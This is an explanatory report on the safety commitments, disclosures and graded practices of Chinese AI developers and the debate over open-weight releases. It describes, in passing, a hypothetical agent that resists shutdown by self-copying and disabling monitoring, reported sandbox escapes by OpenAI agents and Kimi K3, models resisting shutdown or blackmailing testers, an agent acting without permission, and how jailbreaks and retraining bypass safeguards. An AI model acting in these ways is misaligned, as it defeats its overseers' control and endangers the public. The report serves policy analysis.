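# The safety practices of Chinese AI developers and the debate over releasing model weights

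## Developers, open-weight models and catastrophic risk

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone with the necessary hardware can download, run and modify. China's leading AI developers release many of their strongest models this way. The leading US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep their strongest models closed, so users can reach them only through servers that the developer controls or authorises. This difference has led to a long debate about safety. Advocates of open release say it supports research and competition and reduces dependence on a few suppliers, while many safety researchers fear that nobody could recall a dangerous model once copies had spread.

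### The developers

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that build powerful models and release them openly. The best known abroad is DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, has its Qwen team. Moonshot AI in Beijing makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series; its backers include state entities, Alibaba and Tencent. MiniMax and StepFun are also start-ups, while Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance (the parent of TikTok) and the phone maker Xiaomi are large technology companies with their own AI teams.

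The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Developer | Latest flagship | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash (10 September, updated 17 October) | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen4-Max (16 November) | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (23 October) | Yes, since 4 November |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 (23 November) | Not yet |
| MiniMax | M3, followed by M3.1 Flash (19 October) | M3 yes; M3.1 Flash unconfirmed |
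| Tencent | Hy4 Preview (in use by October) | Unconfirmed |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (September) | Yes |

V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in DeepSeek's new family, but DeepSeek (2026) began phasing out the older V4-Pro in its favour and will send V4-Pro's traffic to it until a V4.1-Pro appears. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-Max's predecessor in August but offers only paid access to Qwen4-Max itself. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* quotes the company's promise of smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon". Z.ai has set no date for publishing GLM-5.4's weights but intends to do so once it has finished its safety work, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). The GLM-5.4 row may soon be out of date, since 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) expected a much larger GLM-5.5 in December.

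Public information about Baidu, ByteDance and StepFun is older. Meinhardt and colleagues listed all three among the developers pursuing open models at the end of 2025. Baidu had by then released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

### What weights are, and what "open" means

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, a program shows the model some text, compares the model's prediction with what came next, and adjusts each value to make the next prediction slightly better. The values at the end of training are called weights, or parameters, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program to run them has a working copy of the model.

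DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up about half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Running the model is harder because the weights have to be loaded into the fast memory of specialised chips, but people who don't own these chips can rent them from a cloud company.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes roughly the following levels of access, ranging from secret to fully public. A developer can keep a model entirely to itself, let people use it through an app, or offer an API, which lets customers' own software send requests to the developer's servers. It can also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, without releasing the weights. All of these count as closed. A model becomes open-weight when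 the developer makes the weights available for download.

"Open source" strictly means that a developer releases the training code and data as well as the weights, under a licence with few restrictions, although journalists and companies often use the term for any downloadable model. Bengio and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition, since Meta publishes no training code for them and attaches restrictive conditions. Most Chinese releases are also open-weight rather than open source, because outsiders get the finished model but not the data used to train it.

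Licences also vary in how much they restrict. DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro are tighter, requiring companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to get a separate agreement before selling the model to others as a service, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, requiring providers with revenue above $10 billion to go through a security review, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Such terms restrain companies that a lawsuit could hurt, but they do little to restrain an anonymous user who already has the weights.

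Open-weight models usually have a hosted version as well. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to models whose weights they release, and Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before releasing the weights.

### Why Chinese firms chose open weights

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. A month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Chinese companies had to catch up with less computing power than their rivals. Many started from Llama, whose weights Meta had made available.

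The shortage of chips pushed developers towards designs that get more out of each chip. The most common is the "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on any given piece of text. V4.1-Flash, for example, uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters to read input and 16 billion to write output. Models like this are also cheap for other people to run, which makes them attractive to download. Meinhardt and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and serve clients across several providers. It probably helps such companies that customers can run their models on somebody else's machines.

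It has become less clear how much the chip controls constrain Chinese developers. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of Chinese models for numerical traces of the chips that had generated their random starting values. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT, reports that six recent models from four companies carried the pattern of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. For one DeepSeek model, the researchers reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit on a Blackwell chip. This is good evidence that somebody initialised the model on such a chip, but it doesn't show whether the whole training run used Blackwell chips, where the chips were or who owned them.

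In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering, with open weights and a permissive licence. Its results were comparable to those of OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. The release alarmed investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Alibaba had been publishing Qwen weights well before R1, but R1 showed that a little-known laboratory could win worldwide attention by doing so, and it put pressure on companies that had held back. The clearest case is Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of the loudest defenders of proprietary models in China. The company released open-weight models in June 2025.

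Wide use abroad was a large part of what Chinese developers gained by releasing model weights, even though the open models still trailed the best closed ones. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, against 15.8% for US developers. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese models. More recently, Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* gives 93.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for Chinese models and 22.5 trillion for US ones in one October week on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. I would not treat those figures as global market share, because Global Times is a state newspaper, OpenRouter is one marketplace, and nobody can count the use of private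 copies.

Outside developers also find faults in a model, adapt it to new languages and uses, and make it run on more kinds of hardware. The company that released it can then adopt their improvements. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma describes this as especially useful to a firm trying to catch or displace an incumbent. The company earns income indirectly, from users who later buy hosted access, cloud computing or support. When Meinhardt and colleagues wrote, it was still uncertain whether this would be profitable in the long run, and Alibaba and Z.ai have since become more cautious with their flagship models.

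The Chinese government has encouraged developers to release their models openly. Its 2017 AI plan favoured open source, and its diplomats now present open models as a fairer offer to poorer countries than closed American ones. But DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous, so official policy only partly explains why Chinese developers release open models.

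### Three kinds of catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass casualties or damage on a national scale. Most of the debate concerns three ways such harm could occur.

One catastrophic risk is that AI models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Someone with a little laboratory training who wants to spread a dangerous pathogen might fail repeatedly to produce it, because published papers leave out much of the practical knowledge. A capable model could diagnose each failure and suggest what to change. Researchers call the measured improvement in a person's success at such a task "uplift". Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

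Cyberattacks are another catastrophic risk. A criminal group might run many copies of a model on rented machines, have them search the software of hospitals and power companies for unknown flaws, and attack hundreds of targets on the same day. A small group could then do what once took a large team of specialists. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations, according to security analyses by AI companies, though this is far from an attack on that scale.

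Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user. Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, the job of keeping a network running. The agent treats a planned shutdown as an obstacle, copies itself to machines outside the company and switches off the monitoring. If enough copies keep running, the operators may never find them all.

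### Safeguards, and what they act on

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help. A company that hosts its own model can combine several safeguards. If a user asks for help with a chemical weapon, a filter may block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model's training should lead it to refuse. If the model starts to answer anyway, monitors can check its internal computations or written reasoning, and another filter can check the output before the user receives it. The company can also log the exchange, look for a pattern across the account's activity and suspend the user. For agents, it can use a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the model can access, and require human approval for risky actions.

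Developers protect hosted models with safety training, filters, logs and account checks, but none of these is secure alone. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards were meant to block. When this happens on a hosted model, the company can change the filter or the model for all users at once. A downloaded model comes without the company's filters, logs and account checks. It keeps only the safety training in its weights, which the user can change with further training.

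It matters whether a safeguard changes what a model can do or only what it will do. Refusal training mostly does the latter, so the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. Removing dangerous material from the training data is meant to reduce the ability itself. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cybersecurity data. By the company's own figures, the released model solved 81% of the problems in a hard cyber test, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The measure had some effect, but most of the tested ability remained.

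A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and its ability to carry them out need different tests. Counting refusals measures how the developer's released version responds to such requests. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures which harmful tasks the model could carry out if it cooperated, which matters more when strangers can retrain it.

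## What Chinese developers say about safety and what they have promised

Chinese AI developers have signed two sets of voluntary safety promises. One came out of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a Chinese industry alliance launched the other in December that year. Neither is legally binding, but outsiders can judge the companies' conduct against both.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*.

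MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined in February 2025, days before a follow-up summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported. Nvidia and Magic, a Californian company, joined at the same time, bringing the total to 20. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, still counted 20 signatories in September 2025, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). So DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had not signed by then.

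The signatories' main promise was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, meaning a policy that ties defined levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards or to a halt. The full wording is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each company first sets the threshold at which a severe risk from its model would be intolerable, and explains its reasoning with specific examples. It then assesses how close each model comes to that threshold, before release and, where appropriate, during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must reduce the risk before going further. If it can't, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government emphasized that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this last condition.

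Suppose testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the company had listed this ability as an intolerable risk. Filters and account checks might reduce the risk enough for a hosted version. If the safeguards built into the weights were too weak on their own, the company would have to withhold the weights to keep its promise. The Seoul text has no separate clause on open release, so this obligation follows only from its general wording about foreseeable misuse and the effectiveness of safeguards. Each company also sets its own thresholds, and one that set them very high could release almost anything without breaking its promise.

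### The Chinese commitments and their 2025 revision

CAICT drafted the Chinese AI Safety Commitments and released them through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that the industry ministry guides. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 companies as first signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business. Moonshot, StepFun and Xiaomi were not on the list. By January 2026 there were 22 signatories, but it is unconfirmed whether any of those three had joined.

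Chinese companies have some reason to take a voluntary pledge from this alliance seriously, because what they promise may later become law. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that the alliance's working groups made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) released a revised version of the 2024 commitments. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that speaks for the country in international discussions of AI safety. The first five promises in its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) are almost unchanged. The drafters rewrote the sixth, on research into the risks of advanced AI, and added a seventh, on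 international cooperation. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes the new version as putting marginally more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable models.

Companies now promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to prevent it. But the drafters removed a 2024 promise to assess "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. That promise was the closest the Chinese text came to mentioning loss of control, and nothing in the new version replaces it.

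Elmgren and colleagues also reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. An anonymous commenter on their article objected that the revision was a plan for future work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original promises. CAICT reports that 18 companies made such disclosures in July 2025, which partly supports the objection. The published revision also lists no companies as signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it was backing away from its promises.

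### How the two texts compare

Singer concluded from the shared wording that the Chinese drafters probably used the Seoul text as a model. The two texts differ most in what a company must do after a bad test result.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (testers attack the model to find weaknesses) | By insiders and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialists before each release or update; emphasis on reasoning and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
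| Thresholds | Points at which severe risk becomes intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| Transparency | A published safety framework; public reporting on how the company applies it; more detail for governments | Public information on safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
| Halting | No development or deployment if the company can't keep risk below the threshold | No such promise |
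| Open release | No separate promise | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects |

A company could keep all the Chinese commitments and still release a model that its own testers considered dangerous. It would need a process for identifying and reducing risks, but no test result would oblige it to stop. The word "baseline" is also looser than "threshold". In the Chinese text, companies promise to set baselines that fit "actual needs", which lets each company decide what those needs are.

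The Chinese promises are more detailed on ordinary security. Companies promise to detect "data poisoning", the planting of harmful material in training data, and to run regular simulated attacks on their own infrastructure. The promises also directly address the open release of model weights, but they don't specify what measures would be appropriate. CAICT acknowledges that simple safeguards on the provider's side are hard to apply once a model is open.

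Singer suggests that the drafters left out thresholds and halting for an economic reason. The Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the Covid pandemic, and red lines might have looked like a return to heavy regulation. This is plausible, but Singer is inferring the drafters' motives.

### Which promises outsiders can check

The easiest promise to check is the one to publish a safety framework. Outsiders can also see whether a model's documentation describes its capabilities and limits, but they can't easily tell how hard a company's testers tried to break the model or whether the company encrypts its customers' data. They can check the Seoul promise to halt only if a company publishes both its thresholds and its test results, because otherwise they can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

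In October 2025, eight months after the deadline, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled their commitments. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and grades AI companies, listed Z.ai as having published a safety framework that it was still putting into practice. Both accounts may be correct, since fulfilling the commitments takes more than publishing a document.

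Western signatories had a mixed record too. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had carried out their published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades not only to DeepSeek, which had not signed, but also to the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which had both signed in Seoul.

The main evidence on the Chinese commitments is a set of disclosures from July 2025, in which 18 companies described their work under each of the six promises. CAICT, which runs a website for these disclosures, also reports that Tencent and Alibaba have set up internal bodies for AI safety governance, which would meet part of the first promise. But this evidence is largely the companies' own accounts of their conduct, and CAICT thanks both Tencent and Alibaba for helping with its report. CAICT also says the results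 of companies' model tests are hard to compare because the industry hasn't agreed on methods, data or measures.

### What company leaders have said

Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, has probably taken the boldest public position of any head of a Chinese developer. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) covers eight companies, and Zhang was the only one of their leaders to sign. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI had.

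Zhang's signature did not commit Z.ai to anything, and the company has kept building stronger models. But its plan to hold back GLM-5.4's weights until it finishes its safety work shows at least some willingness to delay a release.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. During the debate that followed, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that US companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg Opinion quotes the remarks from Reuters in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column in The Korea Times.

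If Xu is right, the lack of strict thresholds in China is partly a matter of timing, and developers will take catastrophic risk more seriously as their models improve. But they would then face the danger before they had prepared for it. Waiting is especially risky for developers of open-weight models, who can't recall a model after releasing it. Thorbecke also doubts that Chinese models are too weak to cause concern. Chinese companies are investing heavily in agents, and she notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its sandbox during a cybersecurity test. Huawei had signed the 2024 promise to assess uncontrollable elements in agents.

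Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-authored a recent technical paper that raises a similar concern, describing the behaviour of agents as potentially "untrustworthy". This is a researcher's warning about a technical problem, and it does not specify the level of risk at which DeepSeek would withhold a model.

Chinese and American developers use different vocabulary, so someone who searched Chinese executives' speeches only for American terms would miss relevant statements. American companies often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a turning point in history. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese laboratories at the 2026 World AI Conference defined AGI more practically, as "smart enough to do human work", and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford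 China Policy Lab, who argues that many Westerners underestimate Chinese progress on AI systems that improve themselves, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for this work.

### Do chip restrictions leave less for safety testing?

Some Chinese developers blame US policy for part of the gap. Alvin Wang Graylin, who visited the 2026 conference, reports that several people he met there argued that chip restrictions undermine safety because they leave laboratories with fewer resources for testing and make them more likely to cut corners. They said the US would let them have more computing power if safety were a real American priority.

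This argument has some merit. Testing a model thoroughly means running it many thousands of times, often on long tasks in which it uses other software, and every run needs chips. Engineers' time is also scarce, and Graylin describes how adapting models to Chinese chips takes up effort that companies could put into other work. A company that has to choose between testing a finished model again and training the next one may well choose training.

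However, a shortage of chips can't explain the most obvious gaps in the companies' promises. Writing a safety framework, naming a threshold and promising to halt all take almost no computing power. Testing a finished model also generally takes much less computing power than training it, and developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already have enough chips to serve their models to customers. Even if companies had more chips, they might use them to train a stronger model instead of using them for safety.

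The people making the argument also have an interest in its conclusion. Graylin found that export controls and US blacklists were the main complaint among those he met, and that removal from the lists was their most common request. They may still be right, but a published comparison of how much computing power a Chinese laboratory uses for safety tests with and without restrictions would be far more convincing.

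### What "AI safety" means in China

Another defence is that foreigners are applying the wrong standard. In February 2026 Chinese industry insiders said that their companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and that people should not judge them through a Western lens. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* also reports that developers stressed cultural context. Context clearly matters for some harms, since what counts as offensive, or as suitable for a child, varies between countries. It is harder to see how it would matter for a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, which would do much the same damage anywhere.

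The disagreement is partly about the Chinese term *anquan*, which covers both "safety" and "security". This is why the English version of the 2025 commitments uses the two words side by side. An official who speaks of *anquan* in AI might mean protection against accidents, hackers, leaks of personal data or political unrest.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies the Chinese media and the language of the Communist Party, argues that political security comes first. He criticised Singer's view that Chinese and Western companies were converging, and pointed to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, at the top.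 Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments had contributed to the standards, and Colville concludes that the signatories probably promised "safety" in much the same sense.

He also looked at sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standards had helped write. Some treat calls for human rights as a possible threat to the state. When he asked three Chinese models about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 gave stock answers about government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

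Chinese companies sometimes use "safe" to describe products that block politically sensitive content as well as harmful content. In September 2025 Huawei introduced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's model that blocks both, according to Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025). The word "safe" in the name does not imply that Huawei tested whether the model would help with biological weapons.

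Colville's evidence shows that content control shapes what developers test and how their models answer, but not that they ignore everything else. He acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards. Other Chinese institutions have also discussed the dangers that worry Western researchers. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. CAICT's report describes experiments in which American models resisted being shut down or tried to blackmail the people testing them. In September 2026, the Chinese government released a new AI safety framework that raises the possibility of AI development accelerating beyond human control.

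These concerns don't necessarily have high priority. *AI Safety in China #24*, by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term.

CAICT's choice of examples also suggests a gap between Chinese and American companies in how they address catastrophic risks. CAICT uses Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to show how a company can set basic limits for its products, but its example for catastrophic risks is OpenAI's safety framework. Its survey of testing describes a Chinese industry alliance that tests content, data security and ethics, while all the organisations it names as testing for dangerous capabilities are American. CAICT was writing to encourage Chinese companies,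 so it had strong reason to mention a good Chinese example if it knew of one.

Visitors to the 2026 conference had different impressions. Graylin reported that Chinese developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome, rather than as a research priority of their own. His contacts close to regulators defined safety as security and control of information. He thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress in China, but that cooperation against people who misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. The 2025 changes to the industry commitments, which added misuse and dropped uncontrollable agents, fit that assessment.

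Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a major change in thinking since the previous year. He cites President Xi Jinping's opening speech, which a leading safety researcher joked that he could have written himself. But most of Triolo's evidence concerns Xi, universities and state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, while Graylin was describing commercial developers, so both can be right. Graylin also noticed that some safety institutions were paying more attention to loss of control.

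Institutes' interest in safety does not automatically change what companies do. A developer must register a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its content standards before legally launching the model in China. But Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings would automatically affect regulators' approval.

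## What Chinese developers publish about their own safety work

Chinese developers seldom publish safety test results for the models they release. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported on 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express. Only nine, or 1.1%, had a published result by launch.

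### What SemiAnalysis counted

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how the researchers collected 741 models meant for products and 116 research models, and recorded each one's release date, its licence and whether its weights were public. They then searched model cards (developers' descriptions of their models), release notes and technical reports for safety results specific to each model. They counted any number or substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not a general statement that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety.

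The researchers also did not count a flagship's result for its other sizes and versions, which lowers a company's percentage. A company that tests its flagship, publishes the results and releases nine smaller versions on the same day scores one out of ten, while a company that does the same testing but releases only the flagship scores one out of one. There is some reason for the strict rule, because a smaller version may refuse harmful requests less reliably than the flagship. But smaller models are generally less capable, so a missing result for one matters less. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by these percentages, because companies divide and name their versions differently.

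The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 are in neither group, perhaps because their developers made only general claims about safety.

Developers may run safety tests without publishing the results. In the Reuters story *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, Baptista stresses that SemiAnalysis measured public disclosure, not what companies do internally. Chinese companies do run some tests that they don't publish, because regulators require them. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says companies must run and submit a "battery of testing" that takes many hours of staff time, but that the overwhelming majority of that time goes on political and social content. So the unpublished tests we can be most confident about provide little evidence on biological weapons or loss of control.

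SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers, so the 3.6% can't be used to measure how far China lags behind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but their percentage might also be low if every release since 2021 were counted, including small versions.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more informative because it doesn't depend on how many small models a company releases. Moonshot's cyber test figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after the September cut-off and cover only one of those risks.

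For 22 of the 31 models with a published result, the result came out only after launch. Once a model's weights are public, a finding can serve only as a warning.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine Chinese and Western companies, including Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, outside benchmark scores, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas that matched their expertise. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

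The experts graded companies against absolute standards rather than against each other, and each expert decided how heavily to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. On its scale an F is worth 0 and an A+ is worth 4.3.

| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
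| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall** | **C+ (2.66)** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.65)** | **F (0.47)** | **F (0.33)** |

Anthropic scored highest of the nine. The Chinese companies scored much lower, about as low as the weakest Western companies. Z.ai and Alibaba finished above xAI, and DeepSeek finished above Mistral. The hundredth-of-a-point difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

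All three Chinese companies failed in the area of risk assessment, where the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. This area covers dangerous-capability evaluations, trials that measure whether a model gives people uplift, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. No company did well on every part of it. None of the nine had run an uplift trial with human participants on the flagship model the institute examined, and almost none had an independent review of its safety tests.

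The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, compared with a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the evidence here comes from benchmarks that outsiders run, so a company can do fairly well without publishing much itself. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected. They also credited the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission.

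According to the index, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks. But the institute's own November 2025 listing recorded Z.ai as having published one. The reviewers graded Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher than DeepSeek because those two have dedicated safety teams.

The institute also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions, many about whistleblower protection. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply. The reviewers considered it more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted that it had some ways to respond to incidents and to reduce risks from its internal use of models. But they gave it a failing grade on governance because they found no clear governance structure and no channel for whistleblowers. Alibaba scored slightly higher on governance, even though the reviewers cited a case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

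The index lists no progress for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was not among the ten most capable developers when the institute selected companies in April, but the institute kept it in the index because it was still investing in advanced research. DeepSeek released V4 after the selection.

The index gives the three Chinese companies identically worded recommendations. One is to stop relying on the government for a strategy against extreme risks, which it calls "complete passivity". The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, which suggests that companies there may make fewer voluntary promises partly because regulators expect different things of them. But according to the same summary, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. A company that only follows the rules would therefore have no plan for those risks.

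Such a plan would be especially relevant to Z.ai. Its chief executive signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, but Colville, who now follows Chinese AI for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence and self-improving AI as the company's goals.

### What a grade based on disclosure can measure

A grade like this mostly measures what an informed outsider could find out about a company. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. A company could therefore fail despite excellent private tests, or do fairly well with weak tests and thorough documents. Outsiders can't see some important practices at all, such as how much a company spends on protecting its weights from theft.

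For a developer of open-weight models, publishing test results is a safety measure. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers has to decide which tasks are safe to give the model and how to monitor it, and may have nobody who can test for dangerous behaviour. The hospital can use the developer's test results only if they are published. Customers of closed models also benefit from published results, but they have the developer's own filters and monitoring as well.

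The index also leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, StepFun and Xiaomi, and its evidence predates some of the most relevant Chinese papers and announcements of 2026.

### DeepSeek's published tests

DeepSeek has published at least one unflattering result about its own model. Its technical papers compare how often jailbreaks succeed on different models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the China Media Project, reports that they succeeded up to three times as often on DeepSeek's model as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is the kind of specific result that SemiAnalysis was looking for.

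DeepSeek says a "risk control system" resolves the problem. The China Media Project doubts this, because its staff got dangerous instructions from R1 on DeepSeek's own website, where the system was presumably running. Downloaded copies lack the system, so the jailbreak rate without it is more relevant to them.

DeepSeek did not keep up this level of disclosure. Its documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety tests before release, according to Shakeel Hashim's article *The problem with DeepSeek* in Transformer. Hashim accepted that DeepSeek might have run tests privately, and he thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. But he worried that if DeepSeek doesn't check for dangerous capabilities before each release, it could later publish the weights of the first model that has them without knowing.

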